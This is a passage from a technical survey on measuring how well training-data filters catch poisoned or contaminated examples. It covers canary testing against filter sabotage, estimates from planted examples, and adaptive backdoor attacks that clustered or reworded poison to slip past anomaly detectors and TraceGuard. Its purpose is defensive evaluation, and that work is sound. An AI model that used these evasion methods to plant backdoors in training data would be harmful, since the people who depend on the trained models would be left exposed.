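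The ranking on synthetic documents also did not predict which filter would work best in training. Chen and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered data and tested them on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Adding the top-scoring classifier as a second step raised accuracy slightly instead of lowering it. The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones. The top-scoring classifier also used the same model that had written the test documents, which may have helped its score. The researchers read some of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove, but this checks precision and cannot reveal documents the filter missed.

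*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a successor, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared a classifier that removes whole documents with one that removes individual tokens. The document classifier had the higher F1 on test data (0.941 against 0.894), but token filtering was far more effective. Training on unfiltered data took about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the medical performance of the largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The two F1 scores measure success at different tasks, so the higher score did not mean a better filter.

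Rathi and Radford set their thresholds to maximise F1, which weights precision and recall equally, on held-out data. They also tried lower thresholds and found that, with enough training compute, these could make even a weak classifier an effective filter. A developer with a recall target for poison would also have to consider a lower threshold, since the one that maximises F1 may miss too much.

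If a filter's classifier also labels the test set, the test set cannot reveal the documents that the classifier misses. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text by ranking documents with a classifier and removing the highest-scoring ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. For one of their evaluations, they used the same classifier to decide which held-out documents counted as medical, so any medical document it failed to recognise would be missing from that test set. They also tested their models on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and this test doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement. A filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning on PubMed text to match the unfiltered model there. That result measures how easily a model can acquire the missing knowledge, and a developer cannot convert it into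 a recall figure.

The advantage of labelled documents over planted ones is that some come from the real world. But a developer may have few real examples of poison to label, and these will be the ones that somebody has already detected.

### Canary testing in production

A filter may be changed after it passes its test. Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to sabotage one. In an algorithm swap attack, someone replaces the filter with a less accurate version. In an algorithm degradation attack, someone interferes with the filter's development, for example by poisoning its own training data. Either attack would let an adversary get poison into the model's training data without having to make the poison harder to detect.

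Canary testing is a proposed check in which the developer regularly plants known malicious samples that a working filter should catch, and investigates if any get through. The procedure resembles a recall test, but its purpose is to detect a change in the filter, so the canaries do not need to represent native corruptions. Obvious examples are useful because missing one suggests that the filter is not working.

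The developer has to decide how many misses should raise an alarm. Suppose a filter normally catches 99% of canaries, and each run includes 100 new ones. An alarm at five or more misses would go off by chance in about one run in 300. If sabotage lowered recall to 90%, the alarm would go off in about 98% of runs. If it lowered recall only to 98%, the alarm would go off in about 5% of runs, even though twice as much poison would get through. Detecting such a small change takes more canaries or a comparison across many runs.

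Reusing canaries makes the test more sensitive for filters that evaluate each example independently. An unchanged filter should give the same result for a fixed canary every time, provided its calculations are repeatable, so even one changed result is reason to investigate. But an insider who learns which canaries the developer uses could build a sabotaged filter that still catches them. Mixing fixed and new canaries gives some protection against this. Anyone who can change the filter should also have no access to the register of canaries.

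Canary testing cannot detect sabotage that was already present when the developer first measured the filter's normal behaviour. It may also miss a filter that someone has altered to let through only one kind of poison, unless the canaries include that kind. Banerjee and Aarne therefore combine it with other controls, such as requiring several people to approve each update and recording all changes in tamper-proof logs. They also suggest dividing the filter's stages among separate teams, so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this would reduce productivity, could make the filters worse, and would concentrate power in the few people who still know how the stages fit together.

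## When recall on planted examples carries over to real ones

A confidence interval for recall on planted examples applies only to plants of the same kinds. A filter that removes 92% of the plants may remove a larger or much smaller share of the native corruptions, and planting more examples will not show which. The difference in recall depends on how the native corruptions differ from the plants and whether the filter responds to those differences.

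### The conditions for equal recall

Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the filter removes a corruption *x*. The tester draws plants from a distribution *Q*, which gives each possible corruption's share of the plants. Native corruptions follow another distribution, *P*. Ignoring sampling error, planted recall is the average of *r* over *Q*, and native recall is its average over *P*:

planted recall = Σ *Q*(*x*) *r*(*x*)

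native recall = Σ *P*(*x*) *r*(*x*)

Recall on planted corruptions equals recall on native ones if *P* and *Q* are the same. The filter may catch some kinds of corruption more easily than others, but both groups contain those kinds in the same proportions. A tester could guarantee this by drawing the planted examples at random from the native corruptions, but a tester who could identify the native corruptions would not need a planted test.

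They are also equal if *r* is constant, that is, if every corruption is equally easy to catch. The tester can then plant any kind of corruption. Random removal meets this condition, but useful filters rarely do, because they detect features that some corruptions have and others lack.

If the distribution of real corruptions, *P*, differs in a known way from the distribution of planted ones, *Q*, the tester can correct the recall estimate by weighting each plant in proportion to *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). In practice the tester would group corruptions into types and weight the recall on each type by that type's share of the real corruptions.

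| Type | Recall | Share of plants | Share of native corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Average recall | | 91.9% | 68.3% |

Planted recall is 91.9%, and reweighting lowers the estimate to 68.3%. The correction works only if the plants include every native type and the filter catches plants and native corruptions of the same type at the same rate. The corrected estimate is also less precise. Only 100 of 1,000 plants would be type C, and catching 40 of them gives a 95% interval of 31% to 50% for recall on that type. Since type C has half the weight, this alone leaves about 9 points of uncertainty in the corrected estimate.

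When the tester cannot reweight, the gap between planted and native recall is still limited by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between *P* and *Q*:

|native recall − planted recall| ≤ ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The distance is the share of the plants that the tester would have to replace to match the native mix. In the example it is 0.4, because 40% of the plants would have to change from type A to type C. Replacing one corruption with another changes the chance of removal by at most 100 percentage points, so replacing 40% of the plants changes the average by at most 40 points. Native recall must therefore be at least 51.9%. If the tester also knows that *r* is always between 40% and 99%, the largest possible gap shrinks to 0.4 × 59, or 23.6 points, which is the gap in the table.

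The bound is hard to use because *P* is unknown. A developer can only make conditional claims. For example, if planted recall is 92% and no more than 10% of the plants would have to change, then native recall is at least 82%. The developer also has to compare corruptions at the right level of detail. Planted and native documents rarely have identical wording, so comparing exact texts gives a distance close to 1 and a bound that rules out nothing. Comparing types or the filter's scores gives a more useful distance, provided that corruptions with the same type or score are equally likely to be removed.

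For a dataset-level filter, *r* also depends on the other examples in the dataset, so the formulas hold only for a particular amount and arrangement of corruption.

### Error seeding and capture-recapture

Software testers faced the same problem in the early 1970s when estimating how many errors remained in a program. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known errors and counting how many the testers found. *Software Quality* explains that his method assumes testers find the same proportion of planted errors as of real ones.

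A tester might apply the method to a filter by planting 200 corruptions. If the filter removes 180 of them, its planted recall is 90%. Suppose inspectors also find 45 native corruptions among the removed examples. If the filter caught 90% of the native corruptions too, there were 50 in total and it missed 5. But the total would be different if the filter's recall on native corruptions wasn't 90%, even with the same 45 catches.

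| Assumed native recall | Native corruptions in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 5 |
| 50% | 90 | 45 |
| 10% | 450 | 405 |

The tester would see 180 planted and 45 native catches in every row, so they couldn't tell from the test which row is right. The 95% interval for planted recall, 85% to 93%, gives an estimated total of only 48 to 53 native corruptions. That range leaves out the much larger error that would arise if native corruptions were harder to catch than planted ones.

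*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a Polytechnic Institute of New York report for the US Air Force, shows that Mills's estimate is a form of capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals. Biologists catch, tag and release *t* animals, and later catch a second sample of *s* animals. If *c* of the second sample have tags, the estimated population is *st*/*c*. In the filter example, *t* is 200, *s* is 225 and *c* is 180, so the estimate is 250 corruptions, or 50 after subtracting the 200 planted ones.

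Capture-recapture can also work without planted examples. In the report's version, two people debug the same program independently, and the errors the first person finds serve as the tagged animals. A developer could similarly run two filters on the original data and have inspectors confirm the corruptions each one removed. The share of the second filter's confirmed corruptions that the first also caught would estimate the first filter's recall. This method uses corruptions already in the data, so the tester does not have to imitate them.

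The estimate still assumes that every corruption is equally easy to find, and the report describes two ways this can fail. If two searchers use different techniques, they find few of the same errors, so the estimated total is too high and recall looks too low. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, both searchers find mostly the same easy ones, which makes the estimated total too low and recall look too high.

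The second kind of failure is more dangerous for a developer. Suppose a dataset contains 100 easy corruptions and 100 hard ones, and each of two filters independently catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each filter finds 100 corruptions, and they have about 82 in common. The formula gives a total of 122 when there are 200, and it puts each filter's recall at 82% when it is 50%.

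Estimating each difficulty level separately can help. The report describes a hypothetical program with 1,200 easy errors, 600 medium and 200 hard. One debugger finds 500 errors, a second finds 580, and 170 are on both lists. Treating all errors alike gives an estimate of about 1,706 errors in total, well below the true 2,000. Separate estimates for the easy and medium errors are correct, but there is no estimate for the hard ones because the second debugger finds none.

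The report avoids this problem by assuming that the tester already knows the proportions of easy, medium and hard errors. If easy errors make up 60% of the total and there are 1,200 of them, the total must be 2,000. Alternatively, the tester can plant errors in those proportions. In the example, 100 planted errors give the correct total even though the debugger finds no hard errors, because the planted mix matches the native one. A developer looking for unknown poison has no comparable source for the proportions.

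### How native corruptions come to differ from plants

Native corruptions often come in clusters. If many websites copy one set of test questions, or many poisoned examples are written from one template, a filter may catch all of them or none. Planted recall can still be right on average, but recall on any one dataset is less predictable, however precisely the tester measured the average. Suppose a dataset's corruptions come from five sources of equal size, and the filter independently has a 92% chance of catching everything from each source and an 8% chance of catching nothing from it. Recall on that dataset is then 100% with a probability of 66%, 80% with a probability of 29%, and 60% or less with a probability of 5%.

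Earlier filters also change the mix of corruptions. A developer who buys or downloads data usually receives what somebody else's filters let through. Suppose types A, B and C originally make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the corruptions, and an earlier filter had the recall shown in the table for each type. Of every 1,000 corruptions, 6 of type A, 15 of type B and 60 of type C survive. A second filter with the same per-type recall would remove only about 44 of these 81, so its overall recall would be 55%, compared with 92% on the original mix, even though nobody has tried to evade it.

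The drop is smaller if the second filter relies on different signals and catches what the first one missed. The tester can measure the drop by computing recall only on planted examples that survive the earlier filters, but this requires starting with many more of them. The tester can't do this when someone else runs the earlier filter, as when a website deletes suspicious posts before a crawler arrives.

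An attacker can choose a completely different mix from the one in the developer's test. If they plant only type C, recall is 40%, compared with 92% in the test. By the earlier calculation for recall targets, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to survive would have to plant about 3,090 at the average recall, but only 417 of type C. The developer cannot correct for this by reweighting, because the attacker can choose the mix after the test. The relevant figure is worst-case recall, the lowest recall an attacker can force within stated limits on their knowledge and budget.

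How close an attacker gets to the worst case depends partly on feedback about which examples survive the filter. This might come from a service that tells contributors which of their submissions it accepted, or from a developer that publishes its filtered data. Without feedback, the attacker has to guess which type the filter handles badly. Choosing at random among the three types would give an average recall of 78%, though published descriptions of similar filters would allow a better guess. With feedback, the attacker can test a few examples of each type. Ten of each would leave an average of 0.1 survivors of type A, 0.5 of type B and 6 of type C, so the attacker would soon see that the filter handles type C badly. The attacker could also try types that the tester never planted, for which recall could be below 40%.

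Attackers can also coordinate poisoned examples so that each one looks normal to an anomaly detector. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that these detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as random measurement errors. Planting independent examples would not reveal this weakness, even if each were a copy of a real poisoned example, because the filter's decision depends on the whole group.

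### Poison that survives also has to work

An attacker gains nothing from poison that passes the filter but does not change the model. If *e*(*x*) is the effect of one surviving example on the model, the expected effect of planting it is its chance of survival times its effect:

(1 − *r*(*x*)) × *e*(*x*)

The attacker wants the type of poison for which the miss rate multiplied by the poison's strength is largest, and that need not be the type with the lowest recall. The estimate from the planted test can therefore still hold if the poison that the filter misses is also weak.

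A backdoor often works only when the training data contains some minimum number of examples, so differences in effect are easier to express as differences in that number. Suppose 250 documents of type A or B that survive the filter are enough for an attack.

| Type of poison | Recall | Survivors needed | Documents to plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 250 | 25,000 |
| B | 95% | 250 | 5,000 |
| C, as effective as A and B | 40% | 250 | 417 |
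| C, one-twelfth as effective | 40% | 3,000 | 5,000 |

If type C is as effective as the others, the attacker should choose it, and the planted average of 92% is badly misleading. If it is only one-twelfth as effective, the attacker has to plant as many documents as with type B, so the filter protects as well as it would with 95% recall against fully effective poison. The planted average doesn't overstate this protection if type C needs at least about 1,850 documents to get past the filter, because the attacker then has to plant at least the 3,090 documents that the average implies.

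Experiments are needed to determine whether poison becomes weaker as it becomes harder to detect. Koh and colleagues describe the defender's intuition that poison resembling clean data will have little effect on the model, so attackers have to use examples that stand out. If that were right, removing outliers would remove the poison that significantly affects the model.

Koh and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could evade a filter and still do substantial damage by treating the attack as a constrained optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples that most increase the classifier's test error, subject to limits on how many there are and how anomalous each may look to the filter. The resulting attacks got past a range of anomaly detectors and raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% by adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. They also found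 that the trained model can fit poisoned examples with low loss, so discarding the examples it fits worst is not a reliable defence.

These results are for simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They show that the defender's intuition can fail, but they don't measure the size of the trade-off for a language model. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. A developer who had planted only those attacks would have measured high recall and had no warning that other attacks could get past the filters.

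A developer can measure the trade-off for known types by training small models on the planted examples that survive the filter, or on extra examples of the types it tends to miss. The result would be approximate, because the number of surviving examples an attack needs can differ between models and datasets, as the fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed. For types that nobody has thought of, the developer needs a reason to expect that the filter is more likely to catch examples that have more effect. A filter that measures how much an example changes the model provides a better reason than one that looks for unusual wording, because it targets the effect directly. It would still have to account for examples that are harmless individually but work as a group.

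Nobody selects accidental contamination to do the most damage, so its expected harm is each example's chance of getting past the filter times its effect on scores, averaged over the native mix. A type that the filter misses therefore matters only in proportion to how common it is and how much it raises scores. With paraphrased test questions, for example, both recall and the effect on scores need measuring.

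### Artificial faults in software

Software engineers have tested whether planted faults can stand in for real ones. They make mutants, copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The share of mutants that a set of tests detects, called its mutation score, corresponds to planted recall. Real software faults are mostly accidents, so this is an easier case than poison, where an attacker may choose examples to avoid detection.

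Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. They isolated each fix from unrelated changes and generated about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared two versions of the developers' tests that differed only in one test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the version that catches the real fault should also catch more mutants.

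The mutation score rose with the extra test in 362 of 480 comparisons, or 75%. This was partly because the extra test often ran code that the other tests had not reached, which exposes more mutants whether or not they resemble the fault. Among the 258 comparisons where the extra test reached no new code, the score rose in only 59%. In those comparisons, the extra test caught an average of just two more mutants.

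For 95 of the 357 faults, or 27%, the tests that exposed the fault caught no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined these faults by hand and concluded that better rules for making mutants, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type, could cover 32 of them. They saw no obvious rule that would work for the other 63. Most of those involved a flawed algorithm, which a small change to a correct program does not reproduce. These native faults have no weight under *Q*, so reweighting the mutants would not help.

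A second experiment examined whether mutants can show which of two sets of tests is better. The researchers used 35,141 automatically generated sets of tests and 194 faults that some of the sets caught and others missed. For 182 of these faults, the sets that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison was limited to code that both sets reached.

This supports using mutants to rank sets of tests, which is a weaker use than estimating the share of real faults a set will catch. Just and colleagues did not interpret the mutation scores as absolute figures, partly because some mutants behave exactly like the original program and no test can detect them. By analogy, planted corruptions may be more reliable for choosing between two filters than for estimating either one's recall. Even a ranking can be wrong if one filter is better on the planted types of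 corruption and the other is better on types nobody planted.

Earlier evidence for the absolute claim is thin. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults. Just and colleagues report that the 2005 study found no practically significant difference between the detection rates for mutants and real faults. However, only one of the study's eight programs contained real faults, and it had 38 in 5,905 lines of code. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work on that program with a different tool to make mutants and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection.

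Planted examples can also make recall look lower than it is on real ones. Andrews and colleagues found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real faults, so a tester who tries to write difficult examples may underestimate a filter's recall on real data. This would be safer than overestimating it, but it could lead a developer to reject a good filter or to tighten the threshold and lose clean data.

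### Artificial errors in labels

Filters that look for wrongly labelled training examples, such as a photograph of a cat labelled as a dog, are a closer precedent. Testers usually change some of the labels in clean data and count how many changes the filter finds. *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for such filters, describes this as much more common and scalable than asking experts to check the flagged examples. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) used error rates like those in real datasets, whereas some other studies used much higher ones.

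The simplest way to plant label errors is to change each selected label to another class at random, so every cat is equally likely to be mislabelled as a dog. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared labels from paid workers with the correct labels already available for the training images of CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, and found that real mistakes depend on the individual image as well as its class. Some cats were much more likely than others to be mislabelled as dogs.

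Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built a dataset for comparing artificial and real label errors. They searched the web for images of the classes in two existing collections, one of general objects and one of cars. Three to five people then checked whether each image matched its label. The checkers made about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images and found 67,029 with wrong labels. The researchers used these mislabelled images to replace between 0% and 80% of the original images, at ten levels. For comparison, they also randomly changed labels in the original collections at the same ten levels.

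Keeping the error rate the same across conditions matters because a filter's performance can depend on how common errors are as well as on their type. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023), the main experiments changed 60% of labels when the errors were random but 10% when a model picked the most plausible wrong label. The human labels in that study were wrong for 17.23% of CIFAR-10 images and 40.20% of CIFAR-100 images. A difference in recall between these conditions could come from either the type of error or its frequency.

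Jiang and colleagues identified three differences between the web errors and the random ones. Wrongly labelled web images looked more like correct examples of their labelled class, the errors arose image by image, and the images could show things that belonged to none of the dataset's classes. Images that fit none of the classes are like the software faults that no mutant could represent, because swapping labels within a fixed list of classes never produces them.

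They also note that a small change in how researchers generate artificial errors can reverse a conclusion. One study had found that neural networks learn poorly from data with many random labels. Another found that they could cope with very many wrong labels when the errors followed a slightly different distribution. A test with one kind of planted error may therefore fail to predict the result even for another kind of planted error.

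Many filters flag examples with a high loss, where the model's prediction disagrees strongly with the label. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that real errors, which paid workers had identified in text datasets, had losses that overlapped more with those of clean examples than the losses of artificial errors did. At a given threshold, such a filter will tend to catch a smaller share of real errors than of artificial ones, and lowering the threshold to catch more will remove more clean data. A developer with even a small collection of confirmed real corruptions could make the same comparison, though only for types that somebody has already detected.

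Real errors can also be less harmful than artificial ones. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) finds that, in a text classification task, many training methods for handling wrong labels help with artificial errors but not with real ones. Yet an ordinary model performed much better after training on real errors than on the same proportion of artificial ones. In that task, real errors were harder to counter but did less damage, and with that trade-off an estimate that multiplies survival rate by effect could still hold. However, according to *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), recent work on image classification has found that models do substantially worse with human errors than with artificial ones. That paper proposes artificial errors that depend on an image's features, to make planted errors more like human ones.

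The choice of filter can also depend on which errors are planted. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested filters on images and tables with both artificial and real label errors. They let each filter flag as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Recall then equals precision, because for every error a filter misses, it flags one clean example instead. No filter was best in every setting, and performance varied with the type of error, the number of classes, the model and the length of training. But one method, which averages the model's predictions over all of training, was consistently near the top. The test requires knowing how many labels are wrong, so a developer looking for poison in real data could not apply it directly.

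## Poison filters tested on fixed and on adaptive attacks

Most published recall figures for poison filters come from fixed attacks, which were designed without taking the filter into account. Each figure is an average over the attacks the tester planted. An adaptive attack gives a better idea of worst-case recall, because its designer knows the filter and looks for poison that gets past it. The same filter can have very different recall on the two kinds of test.

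### Anomaly detectors and coordinated poison

In a 2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2022, Koh and colleagues showed how large the difference can be. They tested five anomaly detectors on training data for binary classifiers. Each detector scores every example and removes the 5% of each class with the highest scores.

| Detector | Examples it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
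| Slab | Those far from their class average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on the unfiltered data fits badly |
| SVD | Those that stick out from the few directions in which most of the data varies |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The detectors removed more examples than that, so each could in principle have caught all the poison. They did well against earlier attacks, in which the poisoned examples were limited in number and had to be valid inputs, with whole-number word counts for example, but did not have to resemble clean data.

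Koh and colleagues beat the detectors partly by placing poisoned examples close together. The k-NN detector measures the distance from an example to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so it misses a tight group of more than five poisoned examples, however far the group is from everything else. Clustering also weakens the SVD and loss detectors, because both learn from data that includes the poison. A group of similar examples can shift the SVD detector's main directions of variation towards itself, and fitting a group reduces a model's training loss more than fitting one stray example.

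Koh and colleagues prove that clustering poison need not make it less effective against two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression. Suppose the filter accepts a convex region of examples for each class, meaning that any point between two accepted points is also accepted. Then an attacker can produce any model achievable with poison spread across those regions by placing the same amount of poison at only two distinct points, one per class. The proof assumes that the regions are fixed, whereas a real detector's regions shift as the data changes, though usually in the attacker's favour.

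Clustering does little against the L2 and slab detectors, because 3% of the data cannot move a class average far. For these, the attack relies on constrained optimisation, with the filter's own rule as the constraint:

maximise *L*(θ) subject to *s*(*x*) < τ for every poisoned example *x*

Here *L*(θ) is the test loss of the model trained on the clean and poisoned data together, *s* is the filter's anomaly score and τ is its threshold. The threshold depends on the data, including the poison, but for these two detectors it hardly changes. An attack that calculated it once from clean data was still effective.

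An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised test error against each of the five detectors, run one at a time. Adding about 124 poisoned examples to 4,137 clean ones from the Enron collection of emails raised the spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, where the classifier separates positive reviews from negative ones, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 29%.

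These error rates reflect both how much poison survives and how much harm it does. Poison can also cause the filter to discard especially useful clean examples, which recall would not measure either. Koh and colleagues mention this kind of damage but leave it out of their attacks. Poison that passes an automatic filter may still look odd to a person. The text attacks, for example, operated on word counts, which need not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

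Detectors suited to independent anomalies can fail on coordinated ones, so a tester has to plant an entire coordinated attack in a single run. That run is closer to one observation of the filter than to 124 separate ones.

### Poison as a separate cluster in a network's representations

Filters can also use a neural network's internal representation of each input, a list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. When a backdoor works, the network has learned to respond to the trigger, so its representations of poisoned examples often form a separate group from those of clean examples in the same class.

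Three well-known filters train a network on the suspect data and then look for a group of examples whose representations differ from the rest. Activation clustering (2018) sorts each class's representations into clusters and treats an unusually small cluster as suspect. Spectral signatures (2018) finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. SPECTRE (2021) first estimates what clean representations look like, using statistics that a minority of bad examples cannot distort much, and then looks for outliers.

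All three depend on the poison being separated from the clean data. Tan and Shokri in 2020, and Qi and colleagues in 2023, designed attacks that removed much of this separation while the backdoor still worked. A tester who plants only a conventional trigger creates the separation and then measures how well the filter finds it, so high recall on this planted poison is weak evidence that the filter would catch attacks designed to remove the separation.

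Researchers designed later filters to recover the signal or find a better one. ASSET (2023), for example, uses optimisation to separate clean data from poisoned data, and estimates from the data how many examples to remove. *TraceGuard* describes the sequence as an arms race, in which each new detection criterion gives attackers something else to suppress.

### Looking for what an attack needs

*TraceGuard*, a paper from September 2026, describes a filter for datasets that pair images with text. The filter targets properties that poison supposedly needs in order to work. A few hundred poisoned pairs can change a model trained on 100,000 pairs only if many of them push it the same way, and *TraceGuard* argues that this shared push leaves traces in the dataset.

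Let *J* measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, and suppose that the attack succeeds only if poison raises *J* by at least κ. The paper approximates the rise as

Δ*J* = *R* + ε Σ *I*(*z*)

where ε is the share of poison in the data, *z* is a pattern that several poisoned examples share (such as a trigger or a false association), *I*(*z*) is the combined influence of the examples with that pattern, and *R* is everything the approximation leaves out. If *R* alone is too small for success, the shared patterns must supply the rest. With *m* patterns, at least one must satisfy

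*I*(*z*) ≥ (κ − |*R*|) / (ε*m*)

because the largest influence is at least as large as the average.

A pattern has a large influence when many poisoned examples carry it and their effects on the model add up instead of cancelling. The filter cannot calculate this influence because it would need the trained model's gradients and a list of the poisoned examples. Instead, it computes six substitute features from the dataset, using ready-made image and text encoders (networks that produce embeddings).

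| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Neighbor Support, image to text | Whether the ten most similar images have similar texts |
| Neighbor Support, text to image | Whether the ten most similar texts have similar images |
| Neighbor Disagreement | Whether moving to a similar image and then a similar text leads to different examples than moving in the opposite order |
| Image-Text Support Gap | How much less similar the neighbours found through images are in their texts, or the reverse |
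| Text-Span Frequency | How common the example's most frequent short phrase is in the dataset |
| Text-Span Erasure Gain | How much closer the text comes to those of similar images when the filter deletes one phrase |

The researchers acknowledge that the formula does not guarantee that these features will expose poison, so they tested the features on five attacks and on weaker versions of each with the same share of poison. The features moved further from their clean values as the attacks grew stronger. At a 5% false positive rate, a standard score for how well an image matches its text caught at most 13% of the poison in any full-strength attack. The best of the six features caught between 28% and 100%, but the best feature varied by attack.

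This supports the idea that more effective poison is easier to detect, which matters because the harm depends on how much poison survives the filter multiplied by how strongly it affects the model. But the researchers made most of the weaker versions by diluting the false association in each example. An attacker would try to keep the association intact while hiding the traces a filter could detect, so these comparisons cannot show whether hiding poison has to weaken it.

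### From six features to a removal decision

The filter has to combine the features without knowing which attack it faces or how much poison there is. It ranks all examples by suspicion on each feature and combines the results into five rankings. It then counts how many of the five have each example in the top 10%. A clean but unusual example may rank highly in one, while poison that disturbs several relationships should rank highly in more.

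The filter then selects the ranking whose top examples have the strongest support from the others and looks for a cut-off. It considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 70%. For each fraction *p*, it calculates the contrast *c*, which is the average count above the cut-off minus the average count below it. It chooses the fraction that maximises

*p*(*c* − 2)

among those with a contrast of at least 1. If the contrast is 3.3 at 5% and 2.5 at 10%, the scores are 0.065 and 0.050, so the filter chooses 5%.

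This first selection can be poor. The filter revises it by searching for phrases that are common among the selected examples but rare in the dataset, then adding others that contain them and dropping selected ones that don't. If it finds none, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking followed by a sharp drop in the feature's value. On one attack, MP-Nav, these later steps raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%, which moving the cut-off alone could not have done.

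### Results on 19 fixed attacks

The researchers tested the filter with the same settings on all 19 attack configurations and used the poison labels only for scoring. They compared it with three other filters. CLIPScore filtering removes pairs whose image and text match poorly according to a pretrained model. VDC uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies between image and text. Detect-CLIP looks for examples with unusual neighbourhoods in embedding space.

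| Filter | Mean recall | Mean false positive rate | Lowest recall on any attack | Attacks with recall of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceGuard* | 98.4% | 5.4% | 90.0% | 19 |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 0% | 4 |
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 6 |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% | 0% | 0 |

CLIPScore's mean recall describes none of the attacks well, because its recall was above 93% on six and below 27% on the other thirteen. A tester who had planted only those six would have reported a mean of about 97.5%, while an attacker could have chosen either of the two attacks on which CLIPScore caught nothing. Worst-case recall can be no higher than the lowest recall in such a table, since an attacker can use any attack on the list or design a new one. The *TraceGuard* filter's lowest recall was far higher than the other filters' before anyone tried to evade it.

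Models trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. Some of the attacks rarely succeeded even without a filter (0.02% of the time for one and 4.4% for another), so high recall on them is little evidence of protection.

High recall did not always stop an effective attack. The filter caught 91.3% of the poison in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through captions, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up experiment, removing only the poison the filter had detected left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%. The roughly 9% it missed was therefore enough to sustain most of the attack. CLIPScore caught 93.7% of the same poison, and the success rate fell by 46 percentage points. If the difference between these two results is not chance, a small gain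 in recall near the point where an attack starts to fail can reduce its success more than a large gain elsewhere.

The filter's choice of examples mattered more than the number it removed. BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on image-text pretraining, succeeded 4.2% of the time with the filter and 88.8% of the time when the same number of examples were removed at random.

### What happened when the attacker knew the filter

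For the adaptive tests, the researchers gave an attacker full knowledge of the filter and modified three attacks by changing the poisoned images, varying the wording of the poisoned text, or both. They also trained models on the modified poison without filtering, to see whether the attacks still worked. The table gives selected results, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Modification | Recall | Success without filter | Success with filter |
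|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and four wordings | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | None | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Images and four wordings | 80% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

On BadCLIP++, changing both images and text reduced the filter's recall from 100% to 1%, but the changed attack barely worked. It succeeded 8.1% of the time before filtering, while a model trained with all the poison removed showed the target behaviour 5.6% of the time, so the filter had little to prevent. Reporting only recall would have overstated how serious the evasion was.

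Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on image retrieval, gave the opposite result. Two wordings were enough to cut the filter's recall to 12.7%, with no sign that the attack became weaker. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Success rates varied widely between training runs (the unfiltered rate of 33.9% has a standard deviation of 18.9 points), so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. This variation doesn't affect the drop in recall, which doesn't depend on training.

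The features may have been less closely tied to what made Text-Guided Backdoor work. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated each example's influence from a trained model's gradients and correlated it with the features. The strongest correlation for BadCLIP++ was 0.67, while the correlations for Text-Guided Backdoor ranged from −0.05 to 0.26. If a feature is only weakly related to an example's influence, an attacker can suppress it without weakening the attack much. Three attacks are too few to establish that this explains the difference, but a tester could use the same analysis to decide which attacks to adapt first.

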